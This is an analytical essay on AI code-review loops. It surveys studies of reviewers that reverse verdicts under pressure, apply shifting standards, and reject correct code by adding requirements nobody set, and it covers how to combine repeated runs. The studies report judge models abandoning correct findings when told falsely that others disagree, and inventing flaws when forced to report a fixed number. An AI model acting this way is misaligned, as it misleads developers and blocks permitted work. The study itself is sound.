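Cloudflare lets authors argue with the reviewer, but Anthropic doesn't. Anthropic's choice is defensible because language models often change a verdict when someone challenges it, even if the challenge contains no new facts.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a text was toxic or whether an AI had written it. The researchers recorded each model's first verdict and then tried to change it. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the input altered only 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model. But when the researchers pressed the models for ten turns with the false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, the models changed 19–71% of their verdicts, depending on the task. When a second model invented new arguments in response to the conversation, they changed 62–91%. On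 tasks with a correct answer, the changes were mostly away from it.

Consistency on repeated runs was a poor guide to how a model would respond to pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus changed only 2% of its verdicts under trivial changes, the lowest of any model, but 44% under sustained pressure. After a single challenge, GPT-5 changed its verdict 32% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%. A team that tests its reviewer by running it several times on the same code could miss its tendency to change verdicts under pressure.

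Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, found a similar contrast with two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models judged which of two answers to each of 100 prompts was better. They almost never changed their choice when asked again in neutral terms, but changed it in 49% of cases when a follow-up message argued for the other answer. Appeals to outside experts worked better than giving reasons.

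In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer the message would favour without regard to the model's first choice. The models changed 19.4% of their verdicts, yet overall they moved no closer to the favoured answer than they did after a neutral request to reconsider. The message seems to have made the models change their verdicts without persuading them of anything in particular. If so, even an irrelevant reply from the author agent in a review loop might make the reviewer withdraw a correct finding.

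These rates probably overstate the danger in code review. *Jagged Judges* deliberately used items that models were likely to be uncertain about, and neither study gave the judge a code base to check claims against. In MCR-Bench, where the replies came from real developers who weren't trying to trick anyone, trusting the developer too much accounted for only 6.5% of missed defects. An author agent told to get its work approved might push harder than those developers did.

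Developers are also often right to object. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 470 discussions in which developers had replied to an AI reviewer's comment but left it unresolved. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment. In about half of the rest, the developer said the code was intentional or the reviewer was wrong. In one case, the reviewer warned about a problem that the code already handled four lines earlier. A reviewer that ignores replies can't learn from these corrections and may raise the same mistaken objection again. A reply should change the verdict only when the reviewer can confirm it in the code or in a written decision, but this again depends on the reviewer's ability to check.

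### The case for starting afresh

Some developers withhold the history from the reviewer. *This Loop Keeps Finding Bugs My AI Swears Don't Exist* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a loop in which the reviewer gets only the current plan for a piece of software, and a separate fixer gets the plan and the findings. Ahmed argues that in long conversations the model becomes anchored, meaning that its first design influences everything it says later, and that later reviews imitate earlier ones. In this loop, each fresh review found problems that the previous one hadn't mentioned. That may show the benefit of a fresh start, but run-to-run inconsistency would look the same, and Ahmed concedes that two runs on the same input can differ.

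In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work, including code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The model's F1 was 0.286 in a new session that contained only the work. It was 0.217 when the model reviewed the work a second time in the session that had produced it, with the first review still visible. However, a single review in the original session scored 0.271, which is not significantly different from 0.286, so the results don't clearly favor fresh context.

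The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew that claim after rechecking the data and excluding one run with unverifiable records. The remaining result, that a fresh review beats a second look in the same session, also has a weakness, because the reviews in the two conditions were partly in different languages and the scoring relied in part on matching keywords.

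This experiment mostly concerns the history of the original session, which contained all the instructions, drafts and reasoning that went into the work. A separate reviewer agent normally sees little of that history. For a review loop, the question is instead whether the reviewer should see its own earlier reviews.

A follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), comes closer to answering this question. Song used the same 30 pieces of work and gave each a second review in a new session. In one condition the second reviewer saw only the work. In another it also saw the first reviewer's questions and the answers of a model standing in for the author. With the findings of both rounds combined, the reviews scored 0.303 with this history and 0.263 without it. A new method of matching findings to errors raised all the scores, so they aren't comparable with those of the first experiment.

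Without the history, the second reviewer reported more spurious findings and more errors that the first had already found. There were 5.6 of these duplicates per piece of work, against 3.7 with the history, and the scoring penalised them. This supports giving the reviewer some memory. A single review still scored higher, at 0.376, than two rounds with or without the history, because the second round added many more spurious findings than real ones. But nobody revised the work between rounds. In a real loop, the second review has new code to check, so this result isn't a reason to skip it.

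The history also distracted the reviewers. In a pilot, reviewers that saw the questions and answers began to criticise the author's answers instead of the work, a problem Song calls "review target drift". In one case, three of the four new findings in the second round were about the answers. Song then told the reviewers to look for errors only in the work, but the average number of spurious findings fell only from 11.4 to 10.5.

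Song suggests giving the reviewer the work and a structured summary of earlier findings, but not the conversation. The reviewer would start a new session each round without seeing the author's arguments or its own earlier reasoning, but it would know what it had asked for and what became of each request. Song didn't test this. The proposal resembles Cloudflare's record, except that Cloudflare also lets the coordinator read the author's replies. The evidence favours such a compromise over a blank start or a full transcript, but only by inference, since none of these experiments counted reversals.

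### How often deployed reviewers reverse themselves

No deployed review tool appears to have a published count of reversals. Cloudflare is well placed to produce one, because its system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) in 30 days, or about 2.7 reviews per merge request. Its published figures cover costs, delays and the number of findings at each level of severity, but not how often a later finding contradicted an earlier one.

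The large surveys don't fill the gap. In the *Level Up!* survey, Newman, Bird and colleagues asked developers how often they encountered each of 17 problems with AI review, and contradicting earlier advice wasn't among them. The nearest items were about repetition. Of the respondents, 17% said AI review repeated a mistake at least half the time despite instructions not to, and 16% said it repeated points from existing comments that often. The questions were based on interviews with 24 developers, many of whom had heavy review loads. If reversals had been one of their main complaints, the survey would probably have included them. The omission is therefore weak evidence that reversals are not among the worst problems for people who use AI review. It has little bearing on loops in which an author agent obeys every request, because many of these developers read and filter the comments first.

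Cynthia and colleagues didn't report a category for reversals either. They sorted the 470 unresolved discussions into ten patterns. The closest has 12 cases and covers comments about problems that the code already handled, though those fixes may not have come from an earlier round of review. A few reversals could also be among the 67 discussions in which developers called a suggestion incorrect.

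Reversals that the developer obeyed are also unlikely to be found among unresolved discussions. In the full set of 54,713 comments, developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's as resolved, and such rates are commonly used to measure how useful a reviewer is. But if a developer adds a limit on retries at the reviewer's request, removes it at the next request and marks both comments as resolved, the reversal counts as two useful comments.

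## The view that the reviewer has no settled standard

A reviewer with no random variation and a full record of its earlier reviews could still contradict itself if nothing defines what counts as good work. Review instructions often require code that is correct, safe, simple and fast, without specifying how much simplicity the team would give up for safety. The reviewer then has to decide this itself, and may decide differently for each version it reads.

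If reviewers contradict themselves because they have no settled standard, a written requirement should end contradictions that extra runs and longer records can't. The argument for this view is strong, but the evidence is more mixed, partly because most of it comes from judges that compare two texts, and a replication found the best-known effect in code review to be much smaller than first reported.

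### A cycle between two versions

Suppose a deterministic reviewer examines a function that calculates a shipping price from a parcel's weight. Version A is three lines long and doesn't check that the weight is positive. The reviewer points out that a negative weight would give a negative price and asks for a check. The author agent adds one, producing version B. The reviewer now objects that most of the function handles weights the order form would never accept, and asks for simpler code. The author agent removes the check, which restores version A. Because the reviewer is deterministic, it asks for the check again, and the loop continues until it reaches the round limit.

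Each request is reasonable, but no stable ranking of A and B could produce both. Suppose the reviewer gave every version a fixed score u and asked for a change only if the new version would score higher. Asking for the check implies u(B) > u(A), and asking for its removal implies u(A) > u(B), which cannot both be true.

A score with shifting weights could produce both requests. Let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on simplicity, and suppose that B scores 1 for safety and 0 for simplicity, while A scores 0 and 1. Then

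u(B) − u(A) = w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

B is better if w is above 0.5, and A is better if it is below. The missing check stands out in version A, so the reviewer might in effect use a w of 0.7. The clutter stands out in version B, so there the reviewer might use 0.3.

A written requirement ends the cycle, though the final code depends on what it states. If it states that the function must reject weights of zero or less, version A is unacceptable, and the reviewer can ask for simpler code only if the check stays. If it states that the order form validates every weight and the function should be minimal, the reviewer has no grounds to ask for a check.

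A record of earlier rounds would help less. With a rule against reversing its own requests, the reviewer would stop at version B, but only because the author agent started with version A. If the agent had started with B, the loop would have stopped at A, so the starting version would decide whether the function has a safety check.

*From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) describes a harmless version of the cycle. In its experiment, a language model repeatedly tried to make code more readable, starting afresh each time. The code mostly stabilised after some early restructuring, but the model sometimes alternated between a few very similar names for the same thing, presumably because none was clearly better.

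Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, describe the same gap in the written criteria that judges use. In their example, two answers explain how to get to a campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in no more than 12 words. Each answer passes two of the four criteria, so one set of weights makes the first answer win by 0.70 to 0.30 and another set reverses the result. The criteria allow both sets, so a judge that names a winner without stating its weights adds its own value judgement, which Pan and colleagues call "silent value completion".

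Pan and colleagues then tested whether judges would report that such a comparison has no winner. To rule out misreading, they gave six open-weight models the exact result on each criterion instead of the texts. The instructions allowed a model to name a winner only if that answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. With their reasoning mode off, the models handled every clear case correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, the models still chose the same answer after the labels on the two answers were swapped, and it was always the one that won on more criteria, even though the instructions had banned that rule.

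Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements, so this failure to follow instructions may be largely a problem of weaker set-ups. A stronger reviewer is less likely to fix the missing trade-off, because it can't follow a rule that nobody has written. When GPT-6.1-sol judged ordinary text under criteria that didn't say how to resolve conflicts, it failed to state the trade-off behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

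### Preferences that go in circles

Contradictions can also take more than two versions to appear. Suppose three versions of a function rank as follows on three criteria:

| Version | Safety | Simplicity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |

A reviewer that prefers whichever version wins on more criteria will prefer B to A, because B is safer and simpler. It will prefer C to B, because C is safer and faster. But it will also prefer A to C, because A is simpler and faster. Preferences that go in a circle are called non-transitive. In a review loop, each revision would look like an improvement, yet the third would restore the original code. This is harder to notice than a direct reversal because no revision undoes the one before it.

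*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models for such circles at temperature zero. Each model compared three chatbots' answers to the same instructions, two at a time and in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive for 21% to 23%, regardless of the gap in quality between the chatbots.

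A judge that chose at random would produce a circle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of choices are circular. GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore close to guessing. This fits Xu and colleagues' suggestion that it couldn't tell the answers apart and relied mostly on their order. But some of GPT-4-Turbo's circles remained even when the order of the answers didn't affect its choices. Xu and colleagues attribute these to the judge's "latent comparison criteria", which can work like rock-paper-scissors when the answers are close in quality.

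Giving the judges a checklist reduced the circles only slightly. This may be weak evidence against written standards as a remedy, because a checklist that names the criteria without ranking them still leaves the judges to decide how to trade them off.

The judge can instead score each answer separately. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that comparisons based on single scores can't be circular, because numbers always have an order. It also found fewer circular preferences with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In a review loop, scores would help only if the reviewer's requests followed from them, because a reviewer can score version B higher than version A and still ask for a change that leads back to A.

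Later studies disagree about how common the problem is. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers to questions, found circles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, so newer models weren't always better. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports that judges with low average rates can still be inconsistent on particular inputs. Its judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, and between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one circle. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three, and a single circular group was enough to count a document, but on the worst document 30.4% of the groups were circular.

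By contrast, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found circles in at most 1.7% of groups after excluding every group in which the order of the summaries affected a choice. This suggests that order effects cause most circles, but the filter probably also removed many of the closest comparisons, where circles are most likely. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistency on close pairs needn't be a defect, because people disagree about those pairs too. A judge forced to choose between equally good answers will sometimes go in circles even if its standard stays the same.

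Shifting standards and noisy indifference lead to different predictions, which Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Suppose a judge has a single ranking with independent random error. If it prefers A to B in 70% of trials and B to C in 60%, it should prefer A to C in at least 70%, because the gap between A and C is the largest. Seven open-weight models repeatedly compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In nearly all cases, they broke this pattern more than random error could explain, even when the prompt wording and item order stayed the same.

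A mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single noisy ranking. This is the best evidence that some inconsistency comes from competing standards rather than error around a single one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text by millions of people with incompatible values may apply one set of values in one answer and another in the next.

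But the lack of a stated standard can't be the only explanation, because several models also seemed to follow more than one ranking of city populations, which have a correct order. It took nearly five rankings to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers. Patchy knowledge can evidently look like competing values. None of these studies used code reviews, so they make the A-and-B cycle plausible but don't show how often it happens in practice.

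### Reviewers that reject correct code

If a reviewer has no settled standard, it may also hold code to requirements that nobody set. Jin and Chen (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* with more than 700 short programming tasks from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task came with a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. Five models had to decide, without running the code, whether each program met its requirement.

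The models judged programs under three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no. Asking for more made the models stricter. On HumanEval, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs under the first prompt and 73.2% under the third. It accepted almost no buggy programs under the third prompt, but it had accepted few under the first.

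Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrongful rejections by their main reason. The categories closest to a missing standard were these:

- Added requirement: the model rejected the code for breaking a rule that the task didn't contain.
- Unspecified edge case: the model insisted on handling extreme inputs that the task didn't mention.
- Assumed type: the model expected a stricter or different kind of input than the task described.
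- Performance or readability: the model treated speed or style as a condition of correctness.

Added requirements made up 14.1% of the explanations. Claims that the program's logic was wrong, often made without an example to prove it, were the largest category at 48.2%. False claims about boundary conditions made up 13.2%, misreadings of the task 11.7%, and all other categories together less than 13%. By Jin and Chen's figures, then, most wrongful rejections came from mistakes about the code or the task rather than from added requirements.

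Many of these rejections may have been justified. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models and checked whether the programs labelled correct really were. The table shows how often reviewers rejected programs labelled correct.

| Reviewers and labels | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
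| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited programs | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The 60.7% and 20.3% figures both use the original labels, so better labels can't explain the fall. The models, the settings and the way of accessing the models all changed between the studies, and Farrag can't say how much each contributed. Better models probably explain some of the fall. On the audited programs, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% under the explain-and-fix prompt, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

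The benchmark's labels matter for the remaining fall, from 20.3% to 5.9%. The published MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The benchmark's 533 pairs also covered only 91 different tasks, so eight defective programs labelled correct counted 46 times. A reviewer that rightly rejected one of them could be marked wrong several times. Farrag first removed programs that failed stronger tests and counted each program once. He then searched for inputs that made the remaining "correct" programs give wrong answers, and found defects in another 79.

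One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the official solution returns 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. The solution was originally labeled correct, so a reviewer that noticed the error was counted as overcorrecting.

The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. Undiscovered defects in accepted programs would make the reviewers look better than they are. The direction of the original finding still holds, since all six models rejected more programs labelled correct when they had to explain and fix. Their rejection rates rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 on most ways of scoring, about the same as in the original study. With corrected labels, the increase was 2.2 percentage points, or about two extra false alarms in 100 submissions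 of which 10 are buggy.

The replication also provides some unexpected support for this view. Farrag examined all 135 audited "correct" programs that at least one model had rejected under the explain-and-fix prompt. Of these, 77 were defective, 23 had no defect that Farrag could find, and 29 had requirements that left the right answer open. The other six kept their classification from an earlier check. Ambiguous requirements were thus at least as common as clearly mistaken rejections, even in short exercises with a written description, and real pull requests usually leave much more unspecified.

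Whether some of the programs count as defective also depends on the standard. In 22 cases, the program failed only at a numeric limit, such as the largest whole number the language can store. A bank might consider that a bug even if a student didn't. When Farrag counted these programs as correct, the rates of wrongful rejection rose to 5.0% and 8.7%.

### Asking for a fixed number of flaws

Some prompts make the lack of a standard worse by telling the reviewer how many problems to find. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the heating and cooling company Trane Technologies. A model drafted a plan for a software project, then had to identify exactly three flaws and revise the draft. Freeman and colleagues fixed the number to prevent a "vacuous non-critique", a review that approves the draft without finding anything. The risk is real, and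 demanding specific problems is a sensible way to avoid it.

The revised plan beat the draft in all ten trials. However, the same model wrote, criticised, revised and judged the plans, and Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour longer and more structured answers. The revised plan's wins also don't show that each draft had three real flaws. The process stopped after one revision, and a draft that early may well have had three flaws to find.

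In a review loop, the same instruction would eventually force the reviewer to invent flaws. Suppose the work has five real flaws, the reviewer always reports real ones first, and the author agent fixes everything reported. In round one, the reviewer reports three real flaws. In round two, it reports the last two and has to invent a third. From round three on, all its findings are spurious. If they count as blocking, only the round limit can end the loop.

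Such a reviewer may also be especially prone to reversals. Once the real flaws are gone, the easiest things left to criticise are trade-offs, and every earlier fix has a drawback the reviewer can complain about. In the shipping example, the check it asked for in round one would be an obvious target. Asking for up to three flaws, and explicitly allowing none, would keep the review short without creating this pressure to find fault.

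### Writing the standard first

A case from the Looper project shows what can happen when a reviewer has no settled standard. Looper, a nexu-io program that runs coding agents in loops on a developer's own machine, reviewed a pull request that changed 72 files in the security code of another nexu-io project. The review took 26 days and produced about 175 comments. A later report credits Looper with finding eight real bugs, including one that let an attacker bypass the login entirely.

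The same report describes how one reviewer spent 12 days and eight exchanges on the single question of what to do with a request that came from the same machine and had no header identifying the original sender. The software could run behind a proxy, which adds this header to the requests it passes on.

The reviewer first asked for code that refuses access in doubtful cases. The author wrote it, and the reviewer objected that it blocked legitimate local users. The author pointed out the contradiction, and a human coordinator asked the reviewer for its underlying rule. The reviewer replied that the code now let doubtful requests through. The author added a header check, and the reviewer repeated that complaint for three more rounds.

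According to the report, the reviewer applied a different implicit policy in each round because nobody had written one down. The report proposes that whoever writes a security change state its invariants (rules that must always hold) before the review starts, and that reviewers cite them in every objection. For this case, it suggests always giving direct local connections access to the management functions, treating a missing header as a sign of a direct connection, and refusing requests with an empty header. Under these rules, the reviewer couldn't have both demanded that the code refuse the disputed requests and complained that it did.

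This is the closest real match to the A-and-B cycle, but it is one case, and the proposal is untested. Lost memory probably contributed too, because about half of the comments repeated earlier ones and the system kept no record of previous rounds. The proposed rules might also be unsafe. A tunnelling service can make a remote request appear to come from the same machine, and one of the eight bugs was of this kind. A reviewer that follows a bad rule may stop objecting to a real vulnerability.

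Ding and Stevens (2026) provide better evidence in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*. They used language models to rewrite 44 popular Python components without outside code, and tested whether each new version behaved like the original. When reviewers had to tie their findings to a frozen specification, the number of findings per component fell from 19–34 to 4 or 5. Blocking findings fell from 7 to 0 or 1, and revisions stopped breaking compatibility with the original.

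Fewer findings could mean that the reviewers missed more, but this is less likely because the compatibility problems also ended, and the original component provided a check that didn't depend on the reviewer's opinion. The setting was favourable, though, because a team copying existing software already has an unusually complete standard, while a team building something new first has to decide what it wants. Ding and Stevens also didn't count reversals, so their result shows that a fixed specification reduces unnecessary requests but only suggests that it reduces contradictory ones.

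Detailed criteria seem to help with ordinary judging too. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), more detailed instructions made a judge's scores of chatbot conversations less sensitive to the prompt's wording.

### When the reviewer misapplies a clear standard

A reviewer can misapply a clear standard. Jin and Chen's reviewers had a written requirement for every program but still misread it or added to it. The models that Pan and colleagues tested had an explicit rule for conflicts, and those without reasoning often broke it. Reasoning models did much better when they received exact scores, but on real answers that human raters had scored, even GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 conflicts where the rule allowed none.

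*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. It kept 1,000 medical conversations the same but reversed the criterion for judging them, so a judge following the criterion should have reversed its verdict. Verdicts reversed in only 16.8% of cases in the Gemma part of the test and 32.2% in the Llama part. Some of the reversed criteria may not have been true opposites, because a small, old model wrote them and people checked only a selection. Even so, rates this low suggest that the verdicts depended heavily on something other than the written criterion.

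Breaking a standard into smaller questions helps judges agree somewhat more. In *RubricEval* (2026), three judges estimated how often the same answers met their requirements. Their estimates ranged from 55% to 80% when they judged the whole list at once without reasoning, and from 62% to 74% when they reasoned about each requirement separately. The judges had identical requirements, so the remaining gap comes from how they applied those requirements.

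Running the code only partly settles such disputes. Farrag showed the reviewers what each program returned for the examples in its requirement. This lowered wrongful rejections by 1.5 percentage points on the audited programs and had no clear effect with corrected labels. Jin and Chen proposed a stronger check, which runs both the submitted program and the reviewer's fix and overturns the rejection if the fix changes nothing or makes things worse. In their own tests it cut wrongful rejections by more than half on every benchmark, but in Farrag's replication it overturned only 62 of 195.

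The check may have overturned fewer rejections in the replication because more of those rejections were right. In 82 of the 195 cases, the submitted program and the reviewer's fix gave different results for some generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of the 82 cases, and in 57 of those it supported the fix over the submitted program, which the benchmark had labelled correct.

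## The view that differing reviews are useful, and whether they differ enough

Differing reviews can also be an advantage, although the explanations so far treat them as a fault. A proofreader who reads a long document twice usually catches some errors only on the second reading, which doesn't contradict the first. On this view, each review is a partial search that finds some of the problems, so a team that combines several runs finds more of them than a team that relies on one. This explains why findings differ between runs, but it doesn't explain reversals, because more searching can't reconcile two contradictory requests.

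Combining reviews turns up more real problems, but separate runs often miss the same ones, so the gain is smaller than it would be if their misses were independent. Critics of AI peer review in science complain that AI reviews are too much alike.

### Why one review is incomplete

A reviewer agent tends to report only a few findings, however many problems there are. In *SWR-Bench*, a review tool running Gemini 2.5 Pro found 38% of the known problems in pull requests that had only one, but 9% in those that had five or more. Its findings were at least as accurate on the second group, so it seems to have found a smaller share because it stopped too early.

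If one run finds a particular defect with probability 0.5, three independent runs all miss it with probability 0.5³, or 0.125, so at least one of them finds it 87.5% of the time.

A partial search can frustrate developers. In the forum thread *BugBot Not Finding All Bugs First Pass*, a user of Cursor's reviewer describes fixing a trivial problem, after which the next run reported two more serious ones in a different file. After the user fixed those, another run found a worse one somewhere else. The reviewer had nothing left to report after five or six rounds, about 15 minutes apart. The fixes may have caused some of these problems, but most were probably there from the start. Running the reviewer several times before fixing anything could have revealed many of them at once.

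Spurious findings accumulate in the same way. Suppose a reviewer might raise any of ten mistaken objections, each with probability 0.2 per run. One run produces two spurious findings on average, and three runs together produce 10 × (1 − 0.8³), or about 4.9 distinct ones. An author agent that acts on every finding would make more than twice as many unnecessary changes after three runs as after one.

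### What several reviews find together

*SWR-Bench* tested having a model review the same pull request several times, then merging the reviews into one with another model call. With ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%, and F1 from 15.3% to 21.9%. These figures imply a precision of about 17%, the same as for a single review, so merging roughly doubled both the findings that matched a known problem and those that didn't. Some of the unmatched findings may have been right, because the known problems were only those that had led to changes during human review.

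Most of the gain came from the first five reviews, but the cost rose in proportion to the number of reviews. Even so, five merged reviews by the cheaper Flash model scored slightly higher than one by Gemini 2.5 Pro (20.5% against 19.4%) and cost about a third less. Five merged reviews by Pro scored 23.8%. All these models date from 2025, and even the best score is low.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested whether repeated reviews catch more defects and how many correct programs they block. A GPT-5.6 model reviewed each of 260 short programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 eight times. Of these, 110 were defective, meaning they passed the tests shown to the reviewer but failed hidden ones, and 150 were correct, meaning they passed both. A single run blocked 10.7% of the defective programs on average. Counting a program as blocked if any of the eight runs blocked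 it raised this to 30.0%, but also blocked 16.0% of the correct programs. Blocking a defective program counted as a success whatever reason the reviewer gave, so the reviewer may have identified fewer defects than these figures suggest.

The eighth run still added about two percentage points, so the search wasn't finished. But if every run had a 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight independent runs would have caught about 60% of them (1 − 0.893⁸). The eight runs actually caught half that, because the reviewer caught some defects often and others never.

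Dong then pooled 20 runs from three models, which together blocked 48.2% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. The remaining 57 defective programs passed every review. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these, the written requirement didn't determine the behavior the hidden tests checked for. Dong collected these ratings after seeing the results, and one of the raters was the agent that had run the study. If the ratings are right, many of these programs passed because of the missing standard discussed in the previous section, which more runs would do little to fix.

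Better instructions can help as much as extra runs. When Dong added one sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests don't cover, a single run blocked 25 of 56 defective programs instead of 10. It also blocked more of the correct programs, though that increase could be due to chance.

Extra runs also help only if they differ. Dong ran one Claude model at temperature zero, and its verdict varied between runs on 3 of the 110 defective programs. The eighth run added only 0.23 percentage points. A team that makes its reviewer fully deterministic gains consistency but loses any benefit from rerunning it on the same input.

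Another option is to use a second model. Cloudflare reports that when different models search the same code for vulnerabilities, each finds a different share of the bugs. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using the 30 pieces of work and 150 planted errors from the earlier experiments on fresh context. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 85.

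This gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from diversity. On the 29 pieces of work where all the reviews succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, a difference that chance could explain. Of the full 150 errors, Opus matched 56 on its own and GPT-5.4 matched 64. If their searches had been independent, the pair would have matched about 96, but it matched 85. That was also the best result among several possible pairings of runs.

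Mixing in a weak model may not help. In single reviews with the same prompt, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly lower than Opus.

### Which findings come back

A team that combines reviews has to decide what to do with a finding that only one run reported. It could be a real problem that the other runs missed or a mistake that they avoided. Tal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this in Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0, a set of ten small JavaScript web applications. They ran five configurations of Claude models five times on each application with the same instructions, for 250 runs in all.

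They compared the results with 44 findings from Snyk Code, a conventional scanner sold by the security company Snyk, where all five authors work. A finding that doesn't match this reference set is one that Snyk's product doesn't report, and it may still be correct.

| Configuration | Matched findings that recurred in all five runs | Unmatched findings | Unmatched, in one run only | Unmatched, in all five runs |
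|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 Medium | 25 of 25 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 High | 25 of 26 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 Max | 26 of 35 | 36 | 17 | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 29 of 36 | 60 | 37 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 High | 29 of 36 | 54 | 25 | 5 |
| All | 134 of 158 | 161 | 80 | 22 |

The totals add up the five configurations, so a problem that all five found counts five times. Of the findings that matched the reference set, 85% recurred in all five runs, compared with only 14% of the unmatched findings. Half of the unmatched findings appeared just once.

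The scoring probably exaggerates this contrast. A model got credit for a reference finding if it reported the same type of vulnerability, even in a different place. Findings that matched no reference finding counted as the same across runs only if the type, file and line all agreed. An unmatched problem reported at line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next counted as two findings that never recurred.

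The configurations also differed a great deal. The two Opus 4.6 configurations reported little beyond the reference set. The Sonnet configurations found more of the reference vulnerabilities, with an average recall of about 81% compared with 68% for Opus 4.6, but their precision was lower, at about 60% compared with 90%. Opus 4.7 Max cost more than five times as much per run as Opus 4.6 Medium but agreed less with the scanner, as measured by F1.

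### Keeping only findings that recur

If correct findings usually recur and spurious ones usually don't, a team can filter by recurrence. It runs the reviewer three times and keeps only the findings that appear in at least two runs. This resembles majority voting on verdicts, applied to each finding separately. A finding that each run reports with probability p passes the filter with probability

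3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two runs can report it, and the second covers the case where all three do.

| Chance of appearing in one run | In at least one of three | In at least two of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 99.7% | 93.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 48.8% | 10.4% |

The filter keeps nearly all the findings that recur with probability 0.85 and removes about nine in ten of those that recur with probability 0.2. But it does not check whether a finding is correct. If a real defect is hard to notice and each run finds it with probability 0.2, the filtered result of three runs is about half as likely to include it as a single run. The filtered result is less likely than a single run to include any finding with a probability below 0.5, so the filter discards the rare discoveries that are the main reason to repeat a search.

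With more runs, a team can keep findings that recur in a smaller share of them. The forum thread *Bug bot efficiency* quotes Cursor's description of an early version of Bugbot, which made eight passes over each change and shuffled the order of the changed code each time. It grouped similar bugs, dropped those that only one pass had found, and sent the rest to another model to catch false positives. If each pass finds a bug with probability 0.3, the filter would keep that bug 74% of the time. It would also keep a false finding that each pass reports with probability 0.2 about half the time, which may be why Bugbot needed the second model.

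Recurrence can also be used to sort findings instead of discarding them. In *Maintainer input and code review* (2026), a discussion on the news site LWN, a developer with the username devdanzin describes a system that looks for bugs in Python extensions. Two passes work without knowledge of each other, and a third sees what they found. The developer compares where the passes agree and disagree, and treats a finding as independently confirmed when the main coding agent reproduces the bug.

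### When every run makes the same mistake

Two of the Snyk applications show why reproducing a bug is better evidence than agreement between model runs. Both involve SQL injection, an attack in which someone types part of a database command into an input field and the program executes it. One application builds a command from a username in the unsafe way that normally allows this attack, but the function that receives the command only prints it and returns an empty list. All 25 model runs reported an SQL injection, even though there is no database to attack.

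In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that wasn't in the reference set either. This time the code does send the unsafe command to a database, and Tal and colleagues conclude that their scanner probably missed a real vulnerability. The two findings recurred equally often, so no filter based on recurrence could keep one and remove the other. To tell them apart, someone has to read the receiving function or try the attack.

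False alarms often recur in ordinary code review too. Farrag reran 167 reviews that had rejected programs the audited benchmark listed as correct, and only 28 of the rejections became acceptances. Some of the repeated rejections were justified, since many of the programs turned out to be defective. Even so, rerunning a review isn't a reliable way to expose a mistaken rejection.

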